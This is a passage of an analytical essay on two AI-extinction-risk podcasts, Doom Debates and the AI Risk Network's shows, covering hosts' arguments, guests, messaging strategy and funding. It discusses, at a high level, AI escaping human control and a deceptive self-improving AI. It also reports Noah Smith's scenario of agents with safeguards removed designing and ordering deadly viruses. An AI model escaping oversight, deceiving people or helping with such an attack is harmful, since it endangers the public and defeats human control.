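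The argument is easy to follow because everyone knows what curiosity is, and most parents have watched a child climb over a barrier. But it only explains why an AI would want to escape human control, not why it would then want to kill anyone. Roher noticed this gap and asked whether something that smart could equally become a benevolent guide. Curiosity can even be a reason to spare people, as Mike Israetel argued against Shapira.

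Schlossberg, a former school counsellor, had a different objection. She hadn't heard the case for extinction set out this way before, and she took it to depend on AI becoming self-aware, which she doubted. She counts self-awareness as part of intelligence. She could, however, imagine an AI making mistakes so large and so fast that they set off something irreversible. She compared this to *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than to *The Terminator*. Sherman had helped persuade her that AI could end humanity, but she had her own idea of how it might happen.

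A better answer for Sherman's audience came up on his other show. In early May, Warning Shots covered an event on extinction risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had held in Washington. A Chinese scientist there had pointed out that people don't hate ants, but they pave over anthills because they have things to build. This is nearly Shapira's argument, in words anyone can repeat. It includes the step that the curiosity argument lacks, which is that the builders kill the ants without wishing them harm.

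The ant comparison can't show that humans would fail to control such an AI, and Sherman generally relies on testimony for that claim. He told Schlossberg that the companies say their models could cause extinction, that leading scientists agree, and that developers admit they don't fully understand what they are building. People with no technical training can reasonably give weight to this, but it leaves them with little to say to a friend who has heard a different expert. A regular viewer of Doom Debates would at least know which claim to argue about.

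### The two hosts on Warning Shots

Sherman and Shapira agree that superintelligence is likely to end badly, but they react to ordinary news very differently. On Warning Shots, they and Michael Zafiris usually discuss the week's AI stories in about half an hour, and one episode in late April 2026 covered seven. The following week they discussed the US military's decision to put AI models into its classified networks. Shapira thought the government would eventually use AI anyway, and that starting now would leave more time to find the problems. Sherman asked who would notice if a model did something unexpected inside a secret system.

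Sherman then brought up a missile strike that had killed 180 people at a girls' school in Iran, and said he believed AI-assisted targeting was involved. His question about oversight was a good one, and an early start doesn't answer it. The strike is more memorable than the question, but the AI Risk Network's account of the episode offered only Sherman's belief as evidence that AI was involved. Even if it was, the strike would be better evidence of how armies use AI than of whether AI will escape human control.

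Their argument about wages, from around the start of June, went much the same way. Shapira appealed to two hundred years of rising incomes. Sherman described a hundred doctors, 95 of whom lose their jobs to AI. The other five must then compete with those 95, who will work for less, so pay falls for the five as well. The example is far easier to picture than a long-run trend. But it assumes that cheaper medicine wouldn't lead people to want more of it, and that the 95 couldn't find other well-paid work, which is what the two men were arguing about. Shapira conceded that the gains were so far going mainly to people who build AI infrastructure, such as electricians who wire data centres.

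Shapira is often the calmest of the three about current events. When the others worried about companies putting cameras in people's homes to train AI, he said that privacy mattered less than usefulness, and that he already filmed himself at the gym to get feedback from an AI. His main concern is whether humanity can still stop AI, so most weekly news looks minor to him. Sherman pays more attention to whether a story will change how the public sees AI. After a Chinese humanoid robot ran a half marathon faster than any human had, he suggested that visible, physical events like this would affect people in a way that test scores don't.

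Zafiris tends to connect the news to superintelligence. When discussing AI spending, for instance, he said that the world lost some search engines and online shops when the dot-com bubble burst, but that companies were now building towards a system that could deceive people and improve itself. Without this connection to superintelligence, Warning Shots might sound like any other programme about misconduct by technology companies.

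The hosts sometimes reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In April they all supported putting obstacles in the way of new data centres. Shapira thought even a clumsy obstacle was useful because it would slow the industry down. Sherman wanted to show that companies did not have the public's consent to build whatever they liked, a complaint he also made in the mothers' episode. The hosts had already discussed consent in Warning Shots' *The Letter That Could Rewrite the Future of AI* (2025), which covered a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was scientific proof of safety and public consent. A few months later, The AI Risk Network asked listeners in the notes to *NVIDIA’s CEO Says AGI Is “Biblical”* whether voters deserved a say before companies built giant data centres near their homes.

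### Should the show talk about extinction first?

Sherman has let guests criticise his approach on the show. Jacob Ward, a journalist who wrote *The Loop*, appeared on 20 December 2025 and argued that talking only about extinction alienates the public and weakens the campaign for safer AI. Ward is more worried that people will stop making their own decisions. He thinks convenience alone is enough to make AI dangerous, and uses Google Maps as an early example of what happens to a mental skill when a machine takes it over. He told The Creative Process, an interview podcast, that in twenty years people may not have "the internal compass we once did."

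Ward criticizes both Sherman's tactics and his view of which danger matters most. Sherman could take the tactical advice and begin with everyday decisions, but adopting Ward's priorities would mean making a different show. For Humanity is about human extinction, and people survive the loss of skills such as map reading.

Philip Trippenbach's advice was easier for Sherman to use. Trippenbach spent a decade in journalism at the CBC and BBC and another in communications for global brands. He is now strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public care more about AI risk. In the March 2026 episode, he told Sherman that people working on AI safety had been wrong to reject advertising and public relations, and that they couldn't say the same thing to every audience. He said Google searches about AI and jobs, children and suicide were overtaking searches about AI and extinction.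 He suggested that "this isn't fair" might move people more than "we're all going to die."

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had already argued that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public action. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and extinction gives them nothing to connect to their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* supports talking instead about nearer harms such as lost jobs, which raise public concern. London Futurists, a discussion group that organised an online event around Trippenbach's conversation with Sherman, said people also resent instructions from self-declared elites when they have no chance to help find the solution.

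Sherman was already dealing with some of these obstacles. A mother or a mechanic doesn't sound like a self-declared elite, and his complaint that AI companies never asked for permission is close to "this isn't fair". The search figures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because what people look up may differ from what would make them join a campaign. Trippenbach also spoke six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news.

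Sherman, however, thinks the problem is that people feel powerless. He told Roher in April that, according to polls, about 80% already agree AI is dangerous. If he is right, a gentler message wouldn't be enough, because people would still need to see that they could change something. Data centres are useful for this, since a town council can refuse one. He tried to combine data centres and extinction in his interview with Schlossberg. He explained why AI might cause human extinction, then asked how people would react if he spent ten minutes presenting that argument at one of her meetings. Schlossberg was encouraging, and said she had seen people in the industry's own supply chain change their minds once they understood the full picture.

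For Humanity's content shifted towards data centres. Of the 18 episodes from 2025 that the network described in its listings before Ward's appearance, only Foster's had notes that mentioned data centres. The notes to five of the next ten episodes, from January to early June 2026, mentioned them. Longer notes explain some of the increase, but two of those five episodes were mainly about data centres. One was Schlossberg's. In the other, Jon Billow, an electrical contractor, argued that shortages of power equipment would delay the companies' plans by five to seven years. Jobs also came up more often, though no episode was mainly about them. Children did not become more prominent. Sherman had interviewed a child-safety campaigner and a worried seventh grader in early 2025, well before he spoke to Ward, and the network had since planned a separate show for parents.

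Ward and Trippenbach may have had little to do with the change. In January 2026 Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation, told Sherman that laws would fail against AI companies too, and that campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business through lawsuits, investor pressure and local resistance. Sherman was making the same case by March. That month, at PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, he also debated whether to lead with extinction. By Sparber's reasoning, fighting a data centre is useful because it costs the companies money, whether or not it also introduces people to the subject more gently.

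The wording of the episode notes also changed slightly. Until Trippenbach's episode, the 2026 notes usually ended by inviting people to subscribe for conversations about confronting "the AI extinction threat". In the next episode's notes, this was shortened to "the threat". But the show's general description, which appeared in June alongside an interview about transmission lines and electricity bills, still described the podcast as "solely about the threat of human extinction".

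This alliance is difficult because Schlossberg and Sherman want different things from a data centre company. Schlossberg wants it to stop passing its costs on to the public, and expects construction to slow down once it has to pay them itself. A company rich enough to pay could satisfy many of her neighbours and keep building, but Sherman would still think the company was likely to kill them.

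## Who appears on the shows, and do guests change their minds?

Sherman mostly invites people who can help him reach the public. Even guests who disagreed with him about the danger, such as Jacob Ward and Elena Schlossberg, didn't come to defend the AI companies. Warning Shots relies on its three hosts. Shapira has a harder time finding guests, because a debate show needs people who think he is wrong and will argue with him for an hour or two.

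### Twenty guests in 2026

Shapira's feed had 42 entries for 2026 by 2 June, but only 20 were new conversations with an invited guest. Nine were livestreams or question-and-answer sessions, seven were talks, interviews and debates he did elsewhere, and five were solo pieces, reactions or notices. The remaining entry was a debate from 2023.

Twenty guests appeared in the 20 conversations, because one guest came twice and two shared an episode. The table groups them by the view they arrived with, as far as Shapira's titles and notes show it. A few could also fit in another row.

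| View | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Already worried about extinction | 7 | AI researchers Steven Byrnes and Kevin Zhu; Emad Mostaque, former head of the AI company Stability AI; Justin Helps, a science YouTuber; Harlan Stewart of MIRI; the campaigner Tristan Harris; the film producer Ted Tremper |
| Expected AI to spare humanity | 4 | Noah Smith, an economist; Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist; Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger; Mike Israetel |
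| Want AI sooner, or don't mind it replacing people | 2 | Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher; Lumpenspace |
| Object to the doomers' rhetoric | 2 | John Alioto, an engineer; Steven Balik, a short seller |
| Undecided, or more concerned with something else | 5 | Destiny; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador; Zoltan Istvan, a candidate for governor of California; David Sirota, a journalist; Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps set the Doomsday Clock |

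Allies slightly outnumbered the six guests who clearly disagreed with Shapira about where AI is heading or whether to hurry its development. Shapira told the Frame fellows that an episode with an ally is about 80% interview and 20% debate.

Some guests in the table hold odd combinations of views. Helps puts P(doom) at 70% by 2100, higher than Shapira does, but at only 5% by 2040, so he is closer to the sceptics over the next couple of decades. Vardi signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI, but expects AI to take people's jobs rather than kill them. Adelstein multiplied a chain of probabilities to reach an estimate of 2.6%. Shapira objected that splitting a prediction into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, but the two agreed that a global pause might be necessary.

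Lumpenspace gave a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity, and Shapira reports that Lumpenspace is fine with that outcome. Many worried researchers would give a similar number but would consider the outcome a loss, a difference that P(doom) doesn't measure.

Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", debated Shapira for two hours in May about whether to build it even faster. He has argued for years that a decentralised network like SingularityNET, which he founded, should develop such AI before one company or government can monopolise it. He also expects it to cure diseases and end scarcity, so delay would postpone those benefits.

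Spreading control widely is a reasonable way to guard against a bad owner. It does much less to address Shapira's main fear, that no one will be able to control a superintelligence, and a system running on thousands of machines could be harder to switch off. On a livestream three days later, Shapira spent about 17 minutes reviewing the debate, including nearly seven on what he called "Goertzel's Alignment Blind Spot".

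### Invitations and refusals

Shapira finds many of his opponents on X. When he sees two people arguing about AI there, he quotes their posts and invites them to continue on the show. He and his producer, Ori, also post mock trading cards with a person's photograph and the word "Invited" in giant letters, hoping that a hundred or so people will like them. In February 2026 Shapira put the success rate at about 10% and said it was rising.

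He wants the cards to make it awkward to refuse an invitation. He told the fellows that the show will have succeeded when prominent people can no longer conveniently ignore one. It was still far from that goal, as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had not answered him. He also hoped to have the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks and the psychologist Steven Pinker on the show. None of the 20 guests in 2026 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

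A blogger can argue that developers will learn to control superintelligence, but it would take someone like Amodei to tell listeners what Anthropic would do if a safety test went badly the week before a release. In his reaction episodes, Shapira examines what such people have written, but he can't ask them about what they left out.

How much information the public loses is less clear. Liam Robins, the student who debated Shapira in 2025, thought that people inside the companies would be the first to see doom coming, so he found it reassuring that they weren't sounding the alarm. Shapira replied that inside access matters little, because an ordinary person in 2025 knew more about the direction of AI than the best-informed insider had in 2023. If he is right, an episode with Altman would matter mainly because Altman would have to answer for his decisions in public.

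The sceptics who accept invitations are unlikely to be typical. They tend to have an audience of their own or a theory to promote, and they must enjoy arguing. In December 2025, Shapira debated Michael Timothy Bennett, who has his own formal theory of intelligence, and Devin Elliot, a software engineer and former professional snowboarder who thinks superintelligence is a thousand years away. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 5%, the median in Katja Grace's survey, and would rather work than debate it has little reason to come on.

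Shapira uses his guests as evidence about expert opinion. He told Robins that sceptics such as Robin Hanson, the economist Scott Sumner and the AI critic Gary Marcus reject doom for different reasons, whereas doctors broadly agree on why vaccines work. Robins said he would trust forecasters less if they were similarly divided. But a host who looks for guests with distinctive views will find that their views differ. People can also have different good reasons for the same conclusion. If one sceptic is right that superintelligence is far off, another's worse reason for expecting to survive doesn't weaken that argument.

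Shapira said in May 2026 that he had dropped debates only when the opponent was unknown and the conversation had gone so badly that nobody would want to watch it. Viewers had nevertheless complained about the quality of his April debates with Alioto and Balik on whether doomers incite violence.

### Few women

The show's notes use "she" for only one of the 20 guests, Tang. When Shapira read the fellows a list of 12 notable past guests, one fellow said she hadn't recognised any women on it. The list did include one woman, the poker player and science presenter Liv Boeree. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has also been on the show, in an episode outside this count. She used it to accuse respected people in AI safety of selling out, and Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, lists himself among those she accused.

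Shapira said there are few women to invite and that they get more requests than men do. He called the criticism "pretty valid", asked the fellows for introductions, and said his main plan was for the show to become popular enough to attract a broader audience. There probably are few women among the people who debate AI risk on X. But women are easier to find for a show with a wider subject, as Sherman showed by interviewing mothers, Dorothy Bartomeo and Schlossberg.

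### A debate for $10,000

In May 2026 a challenger paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. Shapira called him 47F, short for the long string of letters and numbers he used as a name on X. The money went into escrow, to be released to Yudkowsky if he turned up. In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) said that Yudkowsky didn't need the money and wanted a challenger to show that he was serious. 47F had earlier offered $5,000 for a debate, and Shapira had volunteered. Shapira ended up hosting the Yudkowsky debate instead, and 47F donated $100 to him.

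The debate appeared on Shapira's personal YouTube channel rather than on Doom Debates. 47F predicted that Shapira would refuse to release it, but Shapira released it within about a day of recording it. Shapira's feed listed 47F as a "Secret AI Lab Director", a title viewers could not check. On a livestream before the debate, Shapira half-jokingly gave Google's AI, Gemini, clues from a screenshot of 47F's phone and asked it who 47F might be. He stopped after viewers objected.

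47F began by saying he forfeited. He then spent much of the next 50 minutes on whether Yudkowsky's words might get AI researchers hurt, and Yudkowsky repeatedly condemned such violence. They said less about whether AI would kill everyone. On that question, 47F mainly argued that nobody can be confident of doom because the future is unpredictable. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers either, but anyone can confidently predict that a particular ticket will lose.

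This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty always favours the optimist, but it assumes that human survival is as unlikely as winning a lottery with one ticket among millions. Someone who expects developers to train AI towards what people want thinks this training makes survival likely, and 47F didn't make them defend that view.

Paying a $10,000 fee shows that a challenger is rich and determined, but it has little to do with how well he knows the subject. Shapira held a post-mortem on his livestream that week, with a segment titled "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment", after the talk show known for on-stage fights.

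### Guests who moved

In July 2025 Shapira said that he had changed only one guest's mind, and that this guest's P(doom) had risen by five percentage points. The guest was Robins, who went from 3% to 8%.

Robins started at 38%, based on his own view of the arguments. He then lowered that figure because earlier predictions of doom had failed, insiders seemed calm, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, thought extinction very unlikely. Together these adjustments multiplied his estimate by about 0.09, bringing it to about 3.4%.

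Shapira argued against the three reductions. He said most of the low forecasts dated from before ChatGPT, and that another respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. He also read out praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Robins dismissed an endorsement from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, but was swayed by one from a former White House security official. By the end, Robins's reductions left about 22% of the original 38% figure, or roughly 8%.

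Robins changed his mind about how far to defer to other people, but not about AI itself. He said his gut feeling was still about 5%. A book endorsement is weak evidence for deciding how far to defer, since publishers don't print unfavourable ones. The change lasted, though, and about a year later he put his P(doom) at 17.42%.

Shapira exaggerated his success with Robins. He said that going from a 3% to an 8% chance of doom was like going from 50% to more than 90%. In odds, Robins moved from about 32 to 1 against doom to 11.5 to 1 against, a factor of 2.8. The same factor would take someone from 50% to about 74%.

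Two better-known guests changed their views in later episodes. Michael Levitt, a Stanford professor who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, came on as an optimist in December 2025. By Shapira's account, he admitted that he hadn't thought of the counterarguments before and revised his beliefs during the conversation. Destiny, who had been agnostic, raised his P(doom) at the end of his episode in February 2026. Shapira put both changes in the episode titles, so viewers are more likely to hear about guests who change their minds than about those who don't.

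Levitt and Destiny were both fairly new to the argument. Guests with a worked-out position, such as Israetel, mostly keep it. One would expect this pattern if the doom train contains points that newcomers haven't considered, but also if newcomers haven't had time to think of replies.

A conversation may also have effects that don't show during the recording. Eneasz Brodski, the podcaster who complained of "train fatigue", told Shapira that he had once defended belief in God and that he changed his mind over months, not because of any single argument.

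### Noah Smith's two episodes

Smith, who writes the popular newsletter Noahpinion, first appeared in an episode released on 5 January 2026. He and Shapira argued about whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself harmless, and whether people would still have plentiful, well-paid work alongside vastly superhuman machines. Smith was more optimistic on both questions, and he put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%.

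Smith came back in March for *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, where Shapira introduced his much higher figure as breaking news. Smith now put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. He thought he might previously have given collapse 1%, so the tenfold rise is from 1% to 10%. The new figure is a hundred times the earlier 0.1%, but those two figures cover different outcomes. Shapira suggested that about half of the 10% might be doom with no recovery, and Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

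Shapira then asked what Smith would have said a year earlier about the same danger. "Probably about ten percent," Smith replied. Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update. Smith said he hadn't been considering that danger. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had got him thinking about a godlike superintelligence, which he still believed would have little reason to kill anyone.

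His new worry was an AI that does what it is told, like a genie. He had expected AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to drift from their instructions as they became more powerful, but they stayed obedient. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells agents with their safeguards removed to design a hundred deadly versions of the COVID virus with long incubation periods. The agents set up a shell company and order the viruses from a laboratory, and the teenager spreads them in public places.

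Smith's P(doom) therefore falls when an AI disobeys people. A disobedient agent might refuse to help the teenager, and a small disaster would warn society before a large one. He pointed out that the US government began monitoring sales of explosive fertiliser only after the Oklahoma City bombing. Shapira expects a system that escapes control to be fatal, so the same news story could raise his estimate and lower Smith's.

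Smith attributed his change of mind to the progress of AI agents and to reading other people's forecasts, and did not mention the first debate as a cause. The debate may have kept him thinking about the subject, but outside events seem to have been the main cause. His estimate has a weak basis. He had asked several AI models for a number, and they began at about 1.5%. He says he "badgered" them up to 10% and couldn't get them any higher. He also recalled a 2023 survey of AI insiders whose answers clustered near zero and near 10%, and thought it wiser to act as if the 10% group were right.

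Smith had not come round to Shapira's view. He said that Yudkowsky's followers had made the danger worse, that their record in Washington was "nil", and that officials there asked him whether he was a follower too. He advised frightening people first about bioterrorism using AI agents because, he said, governments never take drastic action against something that has never happened. Shapira answered that some people in Washington do support MIRI's message, though a few do so only in private. He also wondered why Smith was coaching someone whose P(doom) was five times Smith's own. Smith said 10% was high enough to justify drastic action.

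Smith's rule is too strong as he put it, since many countries banned human cloning even though nobody had cloned a human. But they did so after scientists had cloned a sheep, which supports his milder claim that people respond to dangers slightly beyond what they have already seen.

### Has a guest moved the host?

Brodski's co-host, Steven Zuber, asked Shapira this question in July 2025, and Shapira named David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Shapira used to think mass unemployment would be a minor problem because governments would pay everyone an income. Duvenaud persuaded him that it is another route to doom, because people whose work has no value also lose the power to make institutions look after them, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

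Shapira is harder to persuade in the other direction. In October 2023, before the show existed, he wrote that Quintin Pope's knowledge of machine learning "forced me to update my position", but he didn't say by how much. He gave his P(doom) as 50% in July 2025 and about 50% when Smith asked in March 2026.

Shapira wishes his guests would say what would change their minds, instead of "ducking and weaving". But he told Brodski and Zuber that he himself was like a "camper" in a shooting game, a player who stays in one good spot and shoots whoever comes past. He said the world needs campers right now.

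## Who pays for the shows, and how are they tied to campaign groups?

Doom Debates costs about $150,000 a year to produce and earns about $10,000 a year from YouTube advertising and Substack subscriptions. In late 2025 Sherman's network was spending about $50,000 a month, four times Doom Debates' rate. Both hosts rely on donations, and most of the money each has accounted for came from a single donor.

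### Doom Debates and its largest donor

For the first year of Doom Debates, Shapira worked unpaid and spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on contractors who made clips and thumbnails. In mid-2025 a viewer gave him one Bitcoin, then worth a little over $100,000. In *Why I Started Doom Debates* (2026), he said the gift persuaded him to get serious about production. He hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and paid professionals to build a studio.

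By August 2026 Nagel's salary was $120,000 a year, and interns and other outside help cost another $30,000. Shapira has taken no pay from the show and has promised not to before 2028. He lives on his startup and his savings, so the budget doesn't include a host's salary, which most shows would have to pay. Any spare money goes on marketing, such as sponsoring LessOnline, the conference where he faced a live audience in June.

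Shapira published a breakdown of the donations in August. He updated it on 3 September in Doom Debates' appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*.

| Size of gift | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Other donors above $5,000 | $20,000 and $15,000 | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 |
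| $1,000–$5,000 | 18 donors | 22 donors |
| $10–$500 | 49 donors | 52 donors |

The August gifts add up to between $203,000 and $300,000, depending on where in each band the donors fell, so the largest donor had given between 50% and 74% of the total. Shapira put the total at "over $200k", so the share was probably near 74%. If the list is complete, the Bitcoin must be part of this donor's total, because nobody else had given more than $20,000.

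At that point Shapira needed another $50,000 to keep working at the same pace until the end of the year, and Daniel Brockman gave that amount. The September list has no $50,000 donor, but the top entry rose from $150,000 to $200,000, so Brockman was very probably already the largest donor. Shapira thanked him by name but didn't say whether he had given before. The new total is between $268,000 and $381,000, and the largest donor's share is between 52% and 75%.

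The show is almost 100% viewer-funded, as Shapira says, but a minority of the donors gave most of the money. By September, 52 of the 78 donors had given $500 or less, and together they had supplied at most about 9% of the total.

He says he doesn't rely on small payments because if 1% of a few thousand subscribers paid $10 a month, they would bring in only a few hundred dollars. In February 2026 YouTube advertising was bringing in about $400 a month, and he reckoned he would need 25 times as many views to fund production that way. That would bring in $120,000 a year, enough for Nagel's salary but not for the interns. So he asks viewers who can afford it for at least $1,000. These "Mission Partners" can join a private Discord channel, where they see some episodes early, discuss strategy and, as he put it, can help shape the show.

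Institutions have given Shapira very little. By February he had raised a few thousand dollars from Manifund's users. He had also applied to the media programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies. He knows two of its founders, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, and said they had shown some interest but hadn't yet donated. Tegmark had debated Dean Ball on Doom Debates a few months earlier. It is unclear whether Shapira had already applied by then. If he had, he was hosting a debate while asking one debater's institute for money, and viewers would have had good reason to want to know.

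Doom Debates is a sole proprietorship, so it is not legally separate from Shapira. Manifund, a registered charity, accepts tax-deductible gifts on its behalf. The show therefore has no public tax return of its own, and outsiders must rely on Shapira's figures. These are detailed enough to work out how much he depends on one person.

### Sherman's two nonprofits

Sherman first raised money through Dads Against AGI, which he founded with Louis Berman, a software developer and currency trader. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.) In an appeal from around spring 2025, the group reported raising about $30,000 in the previous year, mainly from listeners and subscribers. Sherman promised to spend all new donations on Google and YouTube advertising.

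Some of the advertising promoted short videos that start with a meme, a life tip or a surprising fact and end with a warning about AI. Sherman called this "stealth-style messaging" and said it reached people who would never search for AI risk. The videos are harder to defend as open advocacy than For Humanity, whose description immediately states the show's purpose, because they don't reveal their purpose until the end.

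Berman himself gave $20,000 in response to the appeal. Sherman thanked him and withdrew the money. The only other donation to the account was $181.

By late 2025 the money was going through GuardRailNow, a Baltimore charity that runs the AI Risk Network. The network listed $198,728 in funding to date. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had given $160,000 (about 80%), Berman had given $25,000, which may include his earlier $20,000, and other private donors had given just under $14,000. The network promotes itself as a Baltimore group outside the "bubbles" of San Francisco, Washington and London, but CAIS, its main known funder, is in San Francisco.

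The network put its costs at about $50,000 a month for four shows, including salaries and advertising. At that rate, $198,728 would last about four months. But For Humanity and Warning Shots were still coming out regularly in June 2026, so Sherman must have found more money, cut costs, or both. Any extra money probably didn't come from small donors. Sherman asked the public for $300,000 in *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, and the appeal's running total stood at $250.

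As a 501(c)(3), the usual kind of US charity, GuardRailNow must make its annual tax returns public, but none seems to have appeared so far. A full return would show its income and what, if anything, it pays Sherman. The network's fundraising page names a team of six, including Sherman, a video editor and a YouTube specialist, but doesn't give their pay. Shapira has published much more informative accounts, although the law requires him to disclose less.

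### Shapira and the campaigns

Shapira led chants at PauseAI protests before he had a show. Around August 2024, two months after the show launched, the podcaster Michaël Trazzi was considering a donation and asked him what listeners should do once they understood the argument. Shapira said an important measure of success was more support for AI safety laws and PauseAI's protests. He promised to survey listeners and count how many joined PauseAI's Discord server through the show. The 2026 fundraising appeals listed watch hours and podcast downloads instead.

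Shapira hoped listeners would come away from a debate understanding both sides, as a neutral host might, but he also wanted some of them to join one side's protests.

PauseAI has volunteer groups in several countries. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, as da Rui and Fournes pointed out in an appeal for PauseAI. In the notes to a question-and-answer episode from around the end of 2025, Shapira asked listeners to support PauseAI and PauseAI US, as well as MIRI and LessWrong. In late 2026 a donor gave a small amount to Doom Debates through a Manifund account called Pause-AI-Canada. This was probably a personal gift, because he complained about the fees on his own credit card.

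Nagel joined Doom Debates in the second half of 2025 from ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies politicians to prevent the development of superintelligence. He had worked on ControlAI's communications for a year, and Shapira credits him with a tenfold growth in its social media presence. He now does nearly everything on the show except host it, including looking for guests, preparing outlines and editing episodes. His P(doom) is about 75%, higher than Shapira's.

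The two people who plan each debate agree on the main question, so a sceptical guest has to rely on them to prepare a fair version of a view they both reject. Nagel's past doesn't make the debates unfair, though, and a campaigner may know the opposing arguments very well.

Shapira's newest tie is to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it involves far more money than his show does. In April 2026 he announced that he was a recommender for the fund, which gives away money from Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is still one of its largest shareholders. Shapira enjoyed the irony that some of Anthropic's money could go to people trying to limit the danger from companies like it.

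The fund planned to give away $20–40 million in its 2026 round. About 40 "speculators", including Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, could first make small, quick grants from budgets of around $250,000 each. Then a dozen recommenders, including Shapira, would each direct roughly $3–4 million, enough to fund Doom Debates for at least 20 years. A grant from a speculator counts in an applicant's favour at the second stage, and speculators who pick good projects get larger budgets in later rounds.

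The role gives Shapira some power over people he might interview. He often interviews researchers and campaigners, many of whom run or work for organisations that could apply to the fund. They have a reason to stay on good terms with him, and he may find it awkward to press someone whose project he has just recommended. He disclosed the role to viewers and urged them to apply. But in February he had told the Frame fellows that he was about to apply to the same fund himself. It is unclear whether he did. His accounts up to September list no grant from it, though most of the money from the 2026 round wasn't due until late in the year.

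### Sherman, CAIS and PauseCon

Sherman's ties to campaigners also go back to the early days of his show. The 2024 documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City* shows him interviewing Elmore as she holds a sign about smarter-than-human AI, according to Fortune (2026).

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. CAIS does technical research on AI safety, advises on policy and tries to inform the public. It also organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers and executives signed. CAIS said that Sherman would be its national spokesperson and would start a network of podcasts with its support. It also planned video advertising, work with influencers and local organising. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said Sherman was building a team there to reach ordinary people.

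Sherman's appointment ended over things he had said about violence, but the podcasts went ahead through GuardRailNow. CAIS hasn't said publicly whether it paid the $160,000 before or after he left. Unlike Doom Debates, which one man started because other people's podcasts irritated him, the AI Risk Network began as part of CAIS's plan to change public opinion.

Berman connects Sherman's shows to PauseAI US. According to Manifund, he lobbies for the group as a volunteer, led the project to create its Government Action Kit, and has written two books on existential risk. He also co-founded Dads Against AGI and is one of GuardRailNow's largest donors. The notes to a March 2026 episode call him a "board member", presumably of GuardRailNow. He therefore helps pay for the shows, probably helps oversee them, and lobbies for a policy they promote. Donors often sit on charities' boards, but Berman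 is unlikely to tell Sherman that the shows are too alarming.

Berman went with Sherman to PauseCon, PauseAI's gathering in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026. PauseAI trained volunteers there in strategy, communications and organising, and ended the weekend with a police-authorised protest. Stuart Russell, whom Sherman had interviewed a few months earlier, gave the keynote. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Russell also warned members of the European Parliament that the world was heading for a loss of control.

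Sherman was there to help the volunteers be more effective. He told them that nothing was working fast enough and that almost nobody was turning up, even though most of the public agreed with them. He then debated Max Winga of ControlAI on whether campaigners should start with extinction or with the harms people can already see. The debate was the centrepiece of the AI Risk Network episode *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Sherman had interviewed Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's new chief executive, who thought job losses, harm to young people and data centres might be the best ways to get people interested in extinction.

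By this point Sherman was as much a participant in the movement as a journalist covering it. Campaigners argue in front of him about what has failed, which his listeners wouldn't hear from an outsider. But the debate in Brussels was about tactics, between people who already agreed that AI might kill everyone. An outside reporter might also have asked Fournes or Winga what would persuade them that a pause was unnecessary.

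### What the hosts ask listeners to do

In February, a Frame fellow asked Shapira what he expected his audience to do to lower P(doom), such as visit a particular page or write to politicians. Shapira said he could do better at giving people specific steps. He suggested they write to Congress, join an occasional protest, talk to people they know and make AI a voting issue. He seldom focuses on one action because he doesn't know which would help most.

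He sees the show as people's introduction to the subject, before they look for something to do about it. He thinks sharing it is one of the most efficient ways to help. He argued that if the show becomes popular enough, politicians will conclude that it represents the people and make policy accordingly. He wants that policy to be an international treaty to pause AI.

His uncertainty is reasonable, because nobody has good evidence on whether a letter to Congress does more to prevent extinction than an hour at a protest. But it is convenient that one of the few actions he is willing to rank highly also helps his own show. His theory about politicians also has a weak step, because they can infer from a podcast's popularity only that many people like it. Politicians can learn what voters think from opinion polls, and if they want to know what voters will act on, they are likely to notice letters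 and votes.

Shapira tells viewers how much he would like them to give to Doom Debates, what the money pays for and when it will run out. He is much less specific about what they can do to help get a treaty signed.

Sherman has usually suggested more actions to his audience than Shapira has, from supporting PauseAI to opposing a local data centre. Both men have supported PauseAI, but Sherman plans to make unsafe AI bad for business, while Shapira hopes for a treaty. The campaign groups clearly haven't given the two shows the same message to deliver.

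### Has the money changed the shows?

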